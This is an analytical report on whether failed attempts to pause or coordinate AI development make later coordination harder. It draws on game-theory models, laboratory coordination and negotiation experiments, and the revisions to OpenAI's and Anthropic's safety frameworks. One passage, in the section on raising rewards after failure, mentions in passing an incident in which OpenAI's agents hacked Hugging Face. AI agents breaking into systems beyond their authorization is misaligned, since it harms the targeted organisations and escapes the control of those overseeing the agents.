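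People disagree about whether AI development is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the race is so dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by ranking mutual restraint first, racing alone second, mutual racing third and restraint alone last. Swapping the top two gives a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has that structure, provided that each developer does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The disagreement is mostly about how likely the winner of a race is to survive it and benefit from winning. Developers may well disagree about this too, in which case some face a trust dilemma and others a prisoner's dilemma.

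A bad precedent can change a developer's decision in an assurance game but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in an assurance game a developer gets 10 from a joint pause, 4 from continuing whatever its rivals do, and 0 from pausing while any rival continues. If q is the chance that all the rivals pause, pausing is worth 10q on average. The developer should pause if q is above 0.4, so a failure that pushes q below 0.4 changes its decision.

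If continuing is instead worth 12 when all the rivals pause, and the other values stay the same, the expected value of continuing is 12q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 8q. This is more than the 10q expected from pausing for every possible q, so the developer continues whatever happened last time.

This changes when the game is repeated. Dasdan analyses a trigger arrangement in which everyone cooperates until an alarm shows that somebody has cheated, after which cooperation ends for good. With the numbers above, a developer that cheats gains 2 once (12 rather than 10) and loses 6 in every later round (4 rather than 10). It gains nothing overall by cheating as long as each round matters to it at least a quarter as much as the one before.

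If developers agree to end cooperation permanently after any breach, one breach causes all the later failures. The agreement relies on this threat to deter breaches. The punishment applies only when someone breaks an agreement, so a proposal that nobody adopted, like the 2023 letter, would not trigger it. The threat may also not be credible, since every developer would gain from cooperating again after a breach.

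### A worked example

In this example of an assurance game, a developer has two rivals and the original payoffs: 10 for a joint pause, 4 for continuing, and 0 for pausing while any rival continues. It doesn't know how willing each rival is to pause. To model how far one failure should lower its expectations, we can describe this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a common choice whose two parameters work like counts. The developer might hold a Beta(7,3) belief if it had, in effect, seen a rival pause seven times and continue three times. The average chance of a pause is then 7/(7 + 3) = 0.70. Each new observation adds one to the matching count, as in a Polya urn that starts with seven "pause" balls and three "continue" balls.

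Before any failure, the chance that both rivals pause is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Pausing is therefore worth 10 × 0.49 = 4.9, so the developer pauses. If both rivals continue, the developer's belief about each becomes Beta(7,4), with an average of 7/11. Pausing is then worth 10 × (7/11)² = 4.05, which is barely enough for the developer to pause again. After a second failure, the average falls to 7/12 and pausing is worth 3.4, so the developer continues.

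| Situation | Chance that each rival pauses | Value of pausing | Value of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, no failure | 7/10 | 4.9 | 4 | Pause |
| Two rivals, one failure | 7/11 | 4.05 | 4 | Pause |
| Two rivals, two failures | 7/12 | 3.4 | 4 | Continue |
| Four rivals, no failure | 7/10 | 2.4 | 4 | Continue |
| Two rivals, two failures, greater danger | 7/12 | 3.4 | 2 | Pause |
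| Two rivals, two failures with a cause that is now fixed | 7/10 | 4.9 | 4 | Pause |

The drop in the value of pausing from 4.9 to 3.4 is path dependence, because only the record of failure has changed. With four rivals and no failures, the value falls to 2.4, since 0.70⁴ is only about 0.24. The increase in rivals is a background trend, and here it lowers the value more than two failures do. If both happened, pausing would be worth about 1.2. An observer who watched two attempts fail while the number of rivals doubled might easily blame the failures, although the extra rivals would have been enough on their own.

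Greater danger has the opposite effect. If developers come to think that an uncontrolled race is worth only 2 to them, pausing is still the better choice after two failures and stops being so only after six. An alarming incident could easily lower their estimate this much. The example assumes that the danger leaves the value of a joint pause at 10, which is optimistic if the systems companies already run are also dangerous.

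The reason for a failure also matters. If both rivals continued because nobody could check compliance, and inspectors now can, the failure shows little about how willing the rivals are to pause, so the belief can stay at 0.70. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that if one side can see the other defect, it can abandon the agreement at once, which reduces what the defector gains.

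Detection also makes conditional commitments possible. If the developer can offer to pause only once it has verified that its rivals have paused, it gets 10 if they pause and 4 if they don't, so it loses nothing by making the offer. Even after two failures, the offer is worth 0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × 4, or about 6. Past failures make the offer less valuable but never make it a mistake. Such commitments are hard to carry out because one developer has to verifiably pause first, or all of them have to stop at the same moment. The registry of if-then plans that Mengesha proposes would at least address the pessimism directly by letting each company see what the others intend to do.

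Several other assumptions affect these results:

- **The strength of the belief.** A developer with a Beta(70,30) belief also starts at 0.70, but has in effect ten times as much evidence behind it. It would take eleven failures, not two, to make that developer continue.
- **Independence.** The calculation treats the rivals' decisions as separate coin tosses, and what one rival does as no evidence about the other. If the developer thought that both had the same unknown willingness to pause, each failure would count twice. Pausing would be worth 5.1 at the start and 3.6 after a single failure, so one would be enough. If instead the rivals always acted together, for instance under a treaty that takes effect only when everyone signs, the chance of a joint pause would be 0.70 however many there were, and the developer would keep trying through seven failures.
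- **Rivals that don't learn.** Each rival has a fixed willingness to pause, and the failure changes only what the developer thinks of it. Real rivals are watching too.

The last of these matters most for the claim that failure makes later coordination harder. If the rivals' willingness to pause is fixed, a failure reveals an existing difficulty, and a developer that becomes more pessimistic may just be getting more accurate. By continuing, it avoids pausing alone, which has a payoff of 0. The failure does harm when the pessimism is wrong or self-fulfilling. Suppose the developer gives up on pausing after two failures. Its rivals see it continue, lower their estimates of its willingness to pause, and continue as well, even if they would have been willing to pause by then. Because nobody pauses, nobody sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

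### The number of rivals and what they know

In the worked example, extra rivals reduce the chance that everybody pauses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that they also make developers take more risks when there is no agreement to join. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team win, but the winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity e measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

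If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. More teams and more enmity both raise the chance. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
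| Only their own | 33% | 60% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 61% |

Adding teams makes a disaster less likely when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety work to stay ahead. The teams in this model have no agreement to verify, and they choose their safety levels once and never interact again, so the result is only limited evidence against the openness that most verification plans depend on. It applies more directly if an agreement makes companies open to one another and then collapses, because they can then see how close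 the race is and no longer have an agreement to restrain them.

The model has no history, so it can't show directly whether a failure makes the next attempt harder. But talks that end in bitterness could raise enmity, which is one of the model's inputs. With four teams that know everything about one another, the chance of disaster rises from 39% at an enmity of 0.5 to 61% at an enmity of 1. Because enmity increases the risk, the paper recommends building trust and merging projects.

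### Models in which time passes

In two models from late 2026, conditions change as developers or countries compete. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries agree to pause frontier AI and monitor each other, but their stock of computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly restarts development can therefore catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years later. Closer monitoring can make up for the lost time until it costs more than the agreement is worth. Cooperation remains worthwhile through month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

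These dates come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. In the scenario, the agreement gets harder to sustain every month even though nobody has cheated or failed, so the difficulty comes from a background trend alone. If a real pause fell apart after two years, people would probably blame a failure of trust, but in a world like Gan's the cause would be this trend.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether past failures matter. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and pacing is stable but mutual racing is not when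 it is high.

In this model, past events affect later decisions through the gap between capability and safety. In the equilibrium with pacing, firms that are level with each other pause if the gap is small and race if it is large. One reason may be that a larger gap requires a longer pause. If capability is three units ahead and safety advances by half a unit a year, safety needs six years to catch up, and existing systems remain dangerous throughout. Two years of racing after a failed attempt to coordinate could therefore leave the firms past the point at which they would be willing to pause, but the same two years of racing would have that effect even if nobody had tried to coordinate. The failed attempt itself makes later coordination harder only if it led the firms to race faster than they otherwise would have, or took the place of an attempt that would have worked.

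For most of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms respond only to current capability and safety. This rules out precedent, since firms at the same levels of capability and safety act the same way whatever happened between them before. When they let firms respond to the whole history, the threat of racing later can help sustain pacing now, much as in Dasdan's trigger arrangement. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing about rivals therefore helps in this model, where firms can respond to what they see, although it does harm in the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues.

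A failed attempt to coordinate probably has the most influence at intermediate levels of risk, where racing and pacing are both stable. The firms' expectations of each other determine which one they end up with, not the technology or the profits. If each firm expects the other to race, both will, and a recent failure is an obvious reason to expect that.

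## Laboratory experiments on groups that failed to coordinate

Economists can test in the laboratory whether a failure makes people expect another one, and avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning groups different histories. They can set payoffs that discourage coordination so strongly that nearly every group fails, then vary how long the failure lasts or what follows it.

### The minimum-effort game

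Most of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, a version of the assurance game in which one laggard spoils the result for everybody. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will choose, and earns:

payoff = a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + c

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes a game in which each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earns $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus $0.10 times their own number. If everybody chooses 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everybody chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. When everybody else chooses 7, a player earns the most by also choosing 7, so the only reason to choose a lower number is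 doubt about what the others will do.

The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in seven groups of 14 to 16. They couldn't talk to each other, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort in their group. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. By the tenth round, 72% of the players were choosing 1, according to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991).

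Pairs coordinate far better than larger groups. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines results from several studies, covering a total of 88 groups.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
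| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most groups fail to coordinate with even six players, the number of companies that signed the White House accord. These groups had no earlier failure to discourage them, so group size alone can produce a record of failure.

Van Huyck and colleagues also changed the rules for some of their large groups after the collapse. When they made effort free (b = 0), 84% of the players chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. They then split some of the same students into pairs. In the pairs that stayed together, 90% of the players reached 7 within seven rounds, even though their large groups had collapsed twice in the previous two hours.

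Crawford concludes that the large groups showed "no history-dependence whatsoever". He found the opposite in a related game, in which payoffs depend on the median effort of nine players and not on the lowest. There, nearly every group settled within ten rounds on whatever its median had been in the first round. One cautious player can't drag down a median, so the group had no strong pull towards the bottom and early choices could stick. (The groups chose their own starting points, so some of the difference between them may come from temperament.)

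If any one company can defeat a pause by continuing development, the pause resembles the minimum-effort game, and a large group would probably fail to coordinate on one whether or not earlier attempts had failed. A safety standard that provides most of its benefit once most companies follow it is more like the median game, where an early failure could do lasting harm.

### Raising the reward after a failure

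*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper 2004, published in final form in 2006) tested a milder remedy than making effort free. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played the employees of a firm in fixed groups of four for thirty rounds. In each round, each student chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned 200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the group), where B is a bonus rate.

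Brandts and Cooper set the bonus rate at 6 for the first ten rounds so that groups would fail. At that rate, a player who raises effort from 0 to 10 loses 50 points unless all three colleagues follow, in which case the player gains 10. The move is worth making only if the player thinks each colleague is at least 94% likely to follow. By round ten, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

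Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most groups. Of the 38 groups stuck at zero that got a rise, 15 had all four members at the maximum ten rounds later, and 11 were still at zero. Large rises worked no better than small ones. With a rate of 14, 7 of 24 stuck groups reached the maximum, compared with 8 of 14 with a rate of 8 or 10, even though a rate of 14 cuts the confidence a player needs in each colleague from 94% to 76%. Brandts and Cooper think the rise works mostly as a signal. Everyone sees it and knows the others have seen it, so they can all move at the same time.

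An alarming incident might have the same effect on AI developers. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the incident changed what companies stood to lose from racing, and they all learned of the hack at about the same time. If Brandts and Cooper are right about signals, the size of the shock may matter less than whether each company knows that the others are alarmed.

Groups kept part of their gains when the bonus rate came back down. In groups whose rate dropped from 14 to 10, the lowest effort rose on average. In groups whose rate returned to 6, effort fell sharply but stayed above its starting level. Eight of those ten groups had climbed above zero before the cut, and four of the eight finished at the level they had reached. In the groups that declined, one or more players cut their effort and the others copied them. When the others kept their effort up, the players who had cut theirs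 raised it again.

Two sets of groups faced a bonus rate of 6, and the groups that had coordinated successfully before did better. This supports the claim that coordination is harder after a failure than after a success. But because this path dependence comes from the earlier success, it provides little evidence about whether a failure is worse than no attempt.

Another comparison comes closer to that, because the experimenters, not the players, decided which groups would have a longer history of low rewards. In ten groups the rate stayed at 6 for twenty rounds before it rose to 14, twice as long as in the others. At first these groups responded to the rise as well as the others did. After about five rounds a modest gap opened, because players who had moved to high effort gave up sooner when their colleagues were slow to follow. Brandts and Cooper attribute this to pessimism after a long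 run of bad results, but call the effect small and the support for it weak. These groups also had only ten rounds left to play, while the others had twenty, so players who raised their effort first had less time to recover their early losses. That may explain part of the gap.

Players in this experiment could see everybody's effort after each round. In related work, Brandts and Cooper showed players only the lowest effort. These groups were about as likely to fail in the first place, but substantially less likely to recover when the bonus rose, probably because players who saw only the minimum couldn't tell when someone else in a failing group was working hard. A developer that restrains itself after a failed agreement will likewise encourage few others unless they can verify what it is doing.

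### Talking

Managers can also help a failing group coordinate by asking for more effort. Brandts and Cooper, in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, let managers of such groups send messages and raise bonuses, and found that the messages were more effective. The best messages simply asked for high effort, pointed out that everybody would gain from it, and implied that the pay was good.

Talking is a less reliable way to help larger groups coordinate. Weber cites experiments in which communication helped small groups but large ones still struggled. In another experiment, letting one member address the whole group before play made no difference. The manager in Brandts and Cooper's experiment is also separate from the employees and can change their pay, so the closest counterpart for AI developers is a government rather than one of the companies.

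### Starting small

If pairs coordinate more easily than large groups, a large group might coordinate well if it starts as a pair and grows. Weber tested this with students at three American universities. Five groups started with twelve members, and the lowest effort fell to 1 in all five. Nine other groups started with two members and added newcomers, nearly always one at a time. The newcomers had seen the result of every earlier round. When these groups reached twelve members, the lowest effort was 7 in three groups, 1 in another three, and 5, 4 and 3 in one group each.

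In three further groups, the newcomers knew nothing of the group's history. All three started well as pairs but were down to 1 by the time they had eight members. A record of success evidently helps only if the people who join know about it. The samples are small, though, and if each group counts as a single observation, the advantage of the informed groups over those that started large is only marginally significant (p of about 0.1).

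In one group, the lowest effort fell by 1 when somebody joined. After this had happened a few times, several members expected it and lowered their own choices in advance, which caused the drop they expected. AI developers could also form self-fulfilling expectations, for instance that an agreement always unravels when a new competitor catches up.

Weber also describes a follow-up in which a participant managed each group and decided how fast it grew. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and the lowest effort dropped. Two of them returned to a small group, grew it more slowly, and ended with twelve people at effort levels of 6 and 7. A failed large agreement might similarly be followed by a successful small one. But the students waiting to join sat quietly and collected a fixed payment, while AI developers left out of a small agreement would go on training models, which makes the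 agreement less attractive to its members.

### A different game

Later attempts to coordinate AI developers have rarely repeated earlier ones, so it matters whether a precedent set in one game carries over to a different one. Devetag (2001) tested this in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games* with about 160 students at the University of Trento. The students played two games of fourteen rounds each, staying in the same groups of seven throughout.

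Devetag had students play two games, the minimum-effort game and a "critical mass" game, and randomly assigned the order. In the critical mass game, each of seven players picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns that many points if at least that many players picked it, and nothing otherwise. Picking 7 earns points only if all seven players do it, while picking 3 needs just three. Some groups played a variant with an extra point for each other player who made the same choice. Because the order was random, we can compare how groups did in a game when they played it first and when they played it second.

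| Game | Reached the best outcome when they played it first | Reached it when they played it second |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effort | 0 of 11 groups | 7 of 12, after either critical mass game |
| Critical mass | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5, after the minimum-effort game |
| Critical mass with extra points | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6, after the minimum-effort game |

The minimum-effort row shows that a good start can help later coordination. Of the seven groups that reached the best outcome in their first game, six also reached it in the later game, compared with one of the other five.

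The bottom two rows cover groups that began with the minimum-effort game. Ten of the eleven ended it at the lowest possible effort, and the eleventh reached an effort level of 3. Four of the five groups that then played the plain critical mass game reached the best outcome, all within five rounds, and the fifth settled just below it, so the earlier failure did no visible damage there. In the variant with extra points, only one group succeeded, the one that had reached 3. Others settled on poor outcomes that fresh groups had avoided.

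Devetag takes this as evidence that failure carries over in one game and not in the other. With so few groups, a gap as large as 1 of 6 against 4 of 6 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Combining the two games gives 5 successes in 11 after a failure and 7 in 12 without one, which is little difference. Devetag suggests a psychological explanation for the quick recoveries. Players earned 7 points from even the worst joint outcome in the minimum-effort game, while 7 was the most anyone could earn in the plain critical mass game. They may therefore have seen anything less than 7 as a loss and taken risks to avoid it. Nobody had tested that explanation at the time.

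Groups that had failed had also had fourteen rounds of practice, and what they learned about how such games work might hide some harm from the failure itself. An experimenter would have to shuffle people into new groups between games to separate the two effects. But the combined effect is the relevant one for a negotiator deciding whether to attempt an agreement, because a real failed attempt also brings practice.

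Precedents may also depend on superficial similarities. Devetag describes a 2000 experiment by Knez and Camerer in which small groups that had succeeded in the minimum-effort game then cooperated more than usual in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect disappeared when the experimenters numbered the choices differently in the two games. If failure carries over in the same way, the collapse of an agreement called a pause would hurt a later pause more than it would hurt a scheme for outside evaluators. But Knez and Camerer tested whether success carries over, and Devetag's results suggest that failure does so less.

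### Deadlocked talks

The players in these games all want the same outcome and have nothing to divide, so they don't bargain. Negotiation experiments do involve bargaining, as treaty talks do, and their results are more discouraging.

In three studies, *Distributive spirals* (O'Connor and Arnold, 2001) compared negotiators who deadlocked with negotiators who reached agreement. Those who deadlocked judged their own performance a failure and entered what O'Connor and Arnold call a distributive spiral, after "distributive" bargaining, in which each side treats the stakes as a fixed sum to fight over. How badly the deadlock affected them depended on their confidence in their own ability.

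In 2005 O'Connor, Arnold and Burris studied how a deadlock affects people's next negotiation. Negotiators who had deadlocked before were more likely to deadlock again, or to reach deals worth less to the two sides combined, than those who had reached agreement. It made no difference whether they faced the same partner or a new one.

This laboratory finding fits the claim best. It suggests that the damage goes beyond distrust of a particular rival, so new negotiating partners wouldn't repair it. But it compares people who failed to agree with people who succeeded, rather than with people who had never negotiated. Selection could also explain the result, since a stubborn negotiator will tend to deadlock with any partner. Experimenters can rule this out only if they decide who deadlocks, for instance by giving some pairs a task on which no agreement is possible. If the task merely leaves little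 room for agreement, many pairs will deadlock, but which pairs do so will still depend partly on the negotiators.

In an experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, pairs of people answered trivia questions and earned money for their joint score. The researchers imposed the initial split, dividing the money equally in some pairs and giving all of it to the higher scorer in others. The pairs then played again and had to negotiate the split themselves. Pairs whose initial split was unequal deadlocked about three times as often as the others.

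That is a large effect, but these pairs had experienced an unequal outcome that somebody else chose, not a failure to agree. An AI agreement that left one company much better off than another might therefore make later talks harder than a proposal that nobody adopted would.

### Fresh starts

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) found that people can recover from a failure quite easily, at least for a while. His groups of five played a public goods game. Each token a player put into a common pot returned half a token to every member, so the group received two and a half tokens and the contributor lost half of one. A player earns more in that round by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Contributions in such games typically start fairly high and then dwindle.

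After ten rounds Andreoni announced that the game would start again, and contributions went back up. The announcement should have changed nothing if the players had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay. *Partners and strangers revisited*, a 1996 replication, also produced results that don't fit simple learning. Unlike Andreoni's, its results did fit the idea that people contribute strategically. According to *Cooperation over finite horizons*, contributions usually jump to a relatively high level after a surprise restart and then decline again.

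Brandts and Cooper saw a similar jump in the ten groups whose bonus rate did not rise after round ten. Average effort rose from 9 to about 16 when the new block of rounds began, but it was back to its old level by round fifteen, and the lowest effort in the groups hardly moved. The fresh start made people willing to try again, but the unchanged incentives soon discouraged them. A few willing people just lose money in the minimum-effort game, whereas in a public goods game they do at least some good because every token contributed counts.

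### Students and companies

Students in Cleveland earned about $26 each from Brandts and Cooper's experiment, including $10 for turning up. They could afford to try high effort for a few rounds because it cost them only pennies. They were also mostly strangers. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) measured how close group members felt to one another and found that closer groups were more likely to reach the better outcomes in minimum-effort games. They confirmed this in a preregistered replication. The executives of AI companies know each other, which may help or hurt coordination depending on how they get on.

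Everyone in a minimum-effort game can see from a payoff table that the best outcome is for all players to choose 7. But AI developers and governments disagree about whether a joint pause would be better than a race, and a failed attempt to coordinate might change their views on that as well as their views of each other. The payoffs in the laboratory are also fixed by the experimenter, so we can't learn anything about entrenchment from these experiments.

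The experiments also moved faster than AI development does. Devetag's groups played 28 rounds in under an hour. Ten failures in a row, minutes apart, with the same people and rules, probably do more to make people expect failure than three or four failures spread over several years, during which the technology and the people change. But quick repetition also gives groups many chances to correct mistaken pessimism, and a player who tries high effort finds out within a minute or two whether the others have followed. A company that slowed its own training to encourage its rivals to do the same might wait months to find out whether they would, and could lose its lead in the meantime.

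## How dropped commitments are justified: experiments and company documents

When an attempt to limit AI development fails, developers may decide that the limit was a bad idea. If they decide this because the attempt failed, rather than because they learned something, the next proposal will meet more resistance than the facts justify.

### Thinking worse of a partner

Di Tella and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, had pairs of people play a game with tokens. One player, the allocator, decided how many of the partner's tokens to take. The partner could accept a private side payment that reduced the total to be shared. The experimenters let some allocators take up to eight tokens and others at most two. Allocators with the higher limit took more, were more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the side payment, and guessed that more people in the partner's position behaved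 unfairly. The limit was no evidence about the partner's honesty, so these allocators seem to have adopted the belief that excused taking more.

A developer that stands to gain a lot from racing might likewise decide that its rivals would never keep to a pause. But the opportunity to gain changed the allocators' beliefs without any agreement between them and their partners having failed. As AI becomes more profitable, this process would make developers more suspicious of each other even if nobody ever proposed a limit. Failed talks could add to that suspicion by giving each side ambiguous behaviour to interpret unkindly.

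### Warming to what seems settled

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied how people judge outcomes they expect but can't control. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, and gave them different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Partisans thought better of a candidate's presidency when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed him, but nonpartisans didn't. In a second study, 203 students judged a possible rise or cut in tuition fees. They minded an unwelcome change less when it seemed likely, and wanted a welcome one less when it seemed unlikely.

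This experiment best fits a failed attempt at coordination. When a proposed pause collapses, people think a pause less likely, and some who wanted one may decide that it wouldn't have done much good. The effect should be strongest among people who care about the outcome, and a later campaign would need those people. Still, a shift on a survey scale is much smaller than giving up a cause, and people who signed a letter about AI have committed themselves publicly, unlike the students thinking about fees.

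*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that compared people's views in the days just before and just after an expected change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably once it had begun. Before a new smoking ban started in Ontario, smokers said that about 15% of their smoking took place in the areas it covered, but afterwards they put the figure at 8%. A few days is too short for most practical benefits of a law to appear, though Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under one.

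AI development was already without limits before anyone tried to change that, so a failed proposal gives people nothing new to get used to. Laurin's result applies more naturally to success. A pause that took effect might gain support within days, even among people who had opposed it. That would favour Katja Grace's case for trying a pause early. It would also make coordination easier after a success than after a failure, but it wouldn't show that failure does any harm. The people in these studies had no shareholders, though, and a company that loses money under a rule has reasons to keep fighting it.

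### A classic result that failed to replicate

Many claims about self-justification go back to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs and may relieve the discomfort by changing those beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been fun. Afterward, students paid $1 rated the task 1.35 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated it −0.05. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough excuse for the lie, so the well-paid students didn't need to persuade themselves that it was true.

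Psychologists call this design induced compliance, and a later version varies how free people feel to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated that version in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after the experimenters stressed that the choice was theirs. Others had little choice about writing one, and a third group chose to write about something neutral. The study found no significant difference in attitude change between the two groups that wrote against their views, although dissonance theory predicts a larger shift among people who feel free to refuse.

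So we can't assume that a company's leaders will come to believe in a decision because they made it freely. But both groups that argued against their own views ended up closer to the essay's position than the group with the neutral topic. Writing out the arguments may have been enough to persuade people. If so, a developer's staff may well come to believe the case against a unilateral pause after spending months drafting it, though they might also believe it because it is a good case.

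### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The April 2025 version also covers what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it could adjust its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

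- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune's summary leaves out OpenAI's conditions for such a release, which are stricter than simple permission to copy a careless rival.

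However, these three conditions are weaker than they look. The first gets easier to meet as more dangerous systems come into use, because each additional one adds less to the overall risk. The last ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 10 and OpenAI's stood at 8. If a rival released a comparable system with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 4, and if another company then released one with safeguards of 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

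A rule like this lets one company take less care because another has been careless, which is a form of path dependence. It is much narrower than the claim that failed coordination makes later coordination harder, because only a rival's release triggers it. The failure of the 2023 pause letter, for example, would not have. OpenAI's stated reasons for revising the framework included the growing number of companies producing frontier models, which is a background trend.

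### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic first promised in September 2023, in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It kept a form of that promise until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opens with the commitment, while version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with a collective action problem, in which what is best for everybody together isn't best for a company acting alone.

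| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable | Recommendations for the whole industry, with the warning that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate | No promise to delay |
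| If Anthropic is clearly ahead | The main commitment applies | Anthropic delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| If all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | The main commitment applies | Anthropic delays as needed until it matches them |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |

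Williams and Freund traced the provision about careless rivals back through the earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it extended the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception stayed in a footnote until 2026. Williams and Freund argue that the commitments were therefore always conditional in principle, but that version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

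That matters most when developers don't know what their rivals are doing. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In a close race with secretive rivals, its default is now to continue rather than stop, as it was before. Like the statements several developers made in mid-2026, these commitments are conditional, and they won't often bind Anthropic unless someone can verify what the other developers do.

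### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a forecast that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic changed the promise before it ever had to pause under it, and was not responding to a particular rival's breach.

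In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) also reviewed what the policy had achieved in two and a half years. It had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. The policy also pushed Anthropic's own staff to build stronger safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic had expected that, when models reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. That mostly didn't happen, for reasons that the company describes in some detail:

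- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before they finished.
- **Politics.** The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
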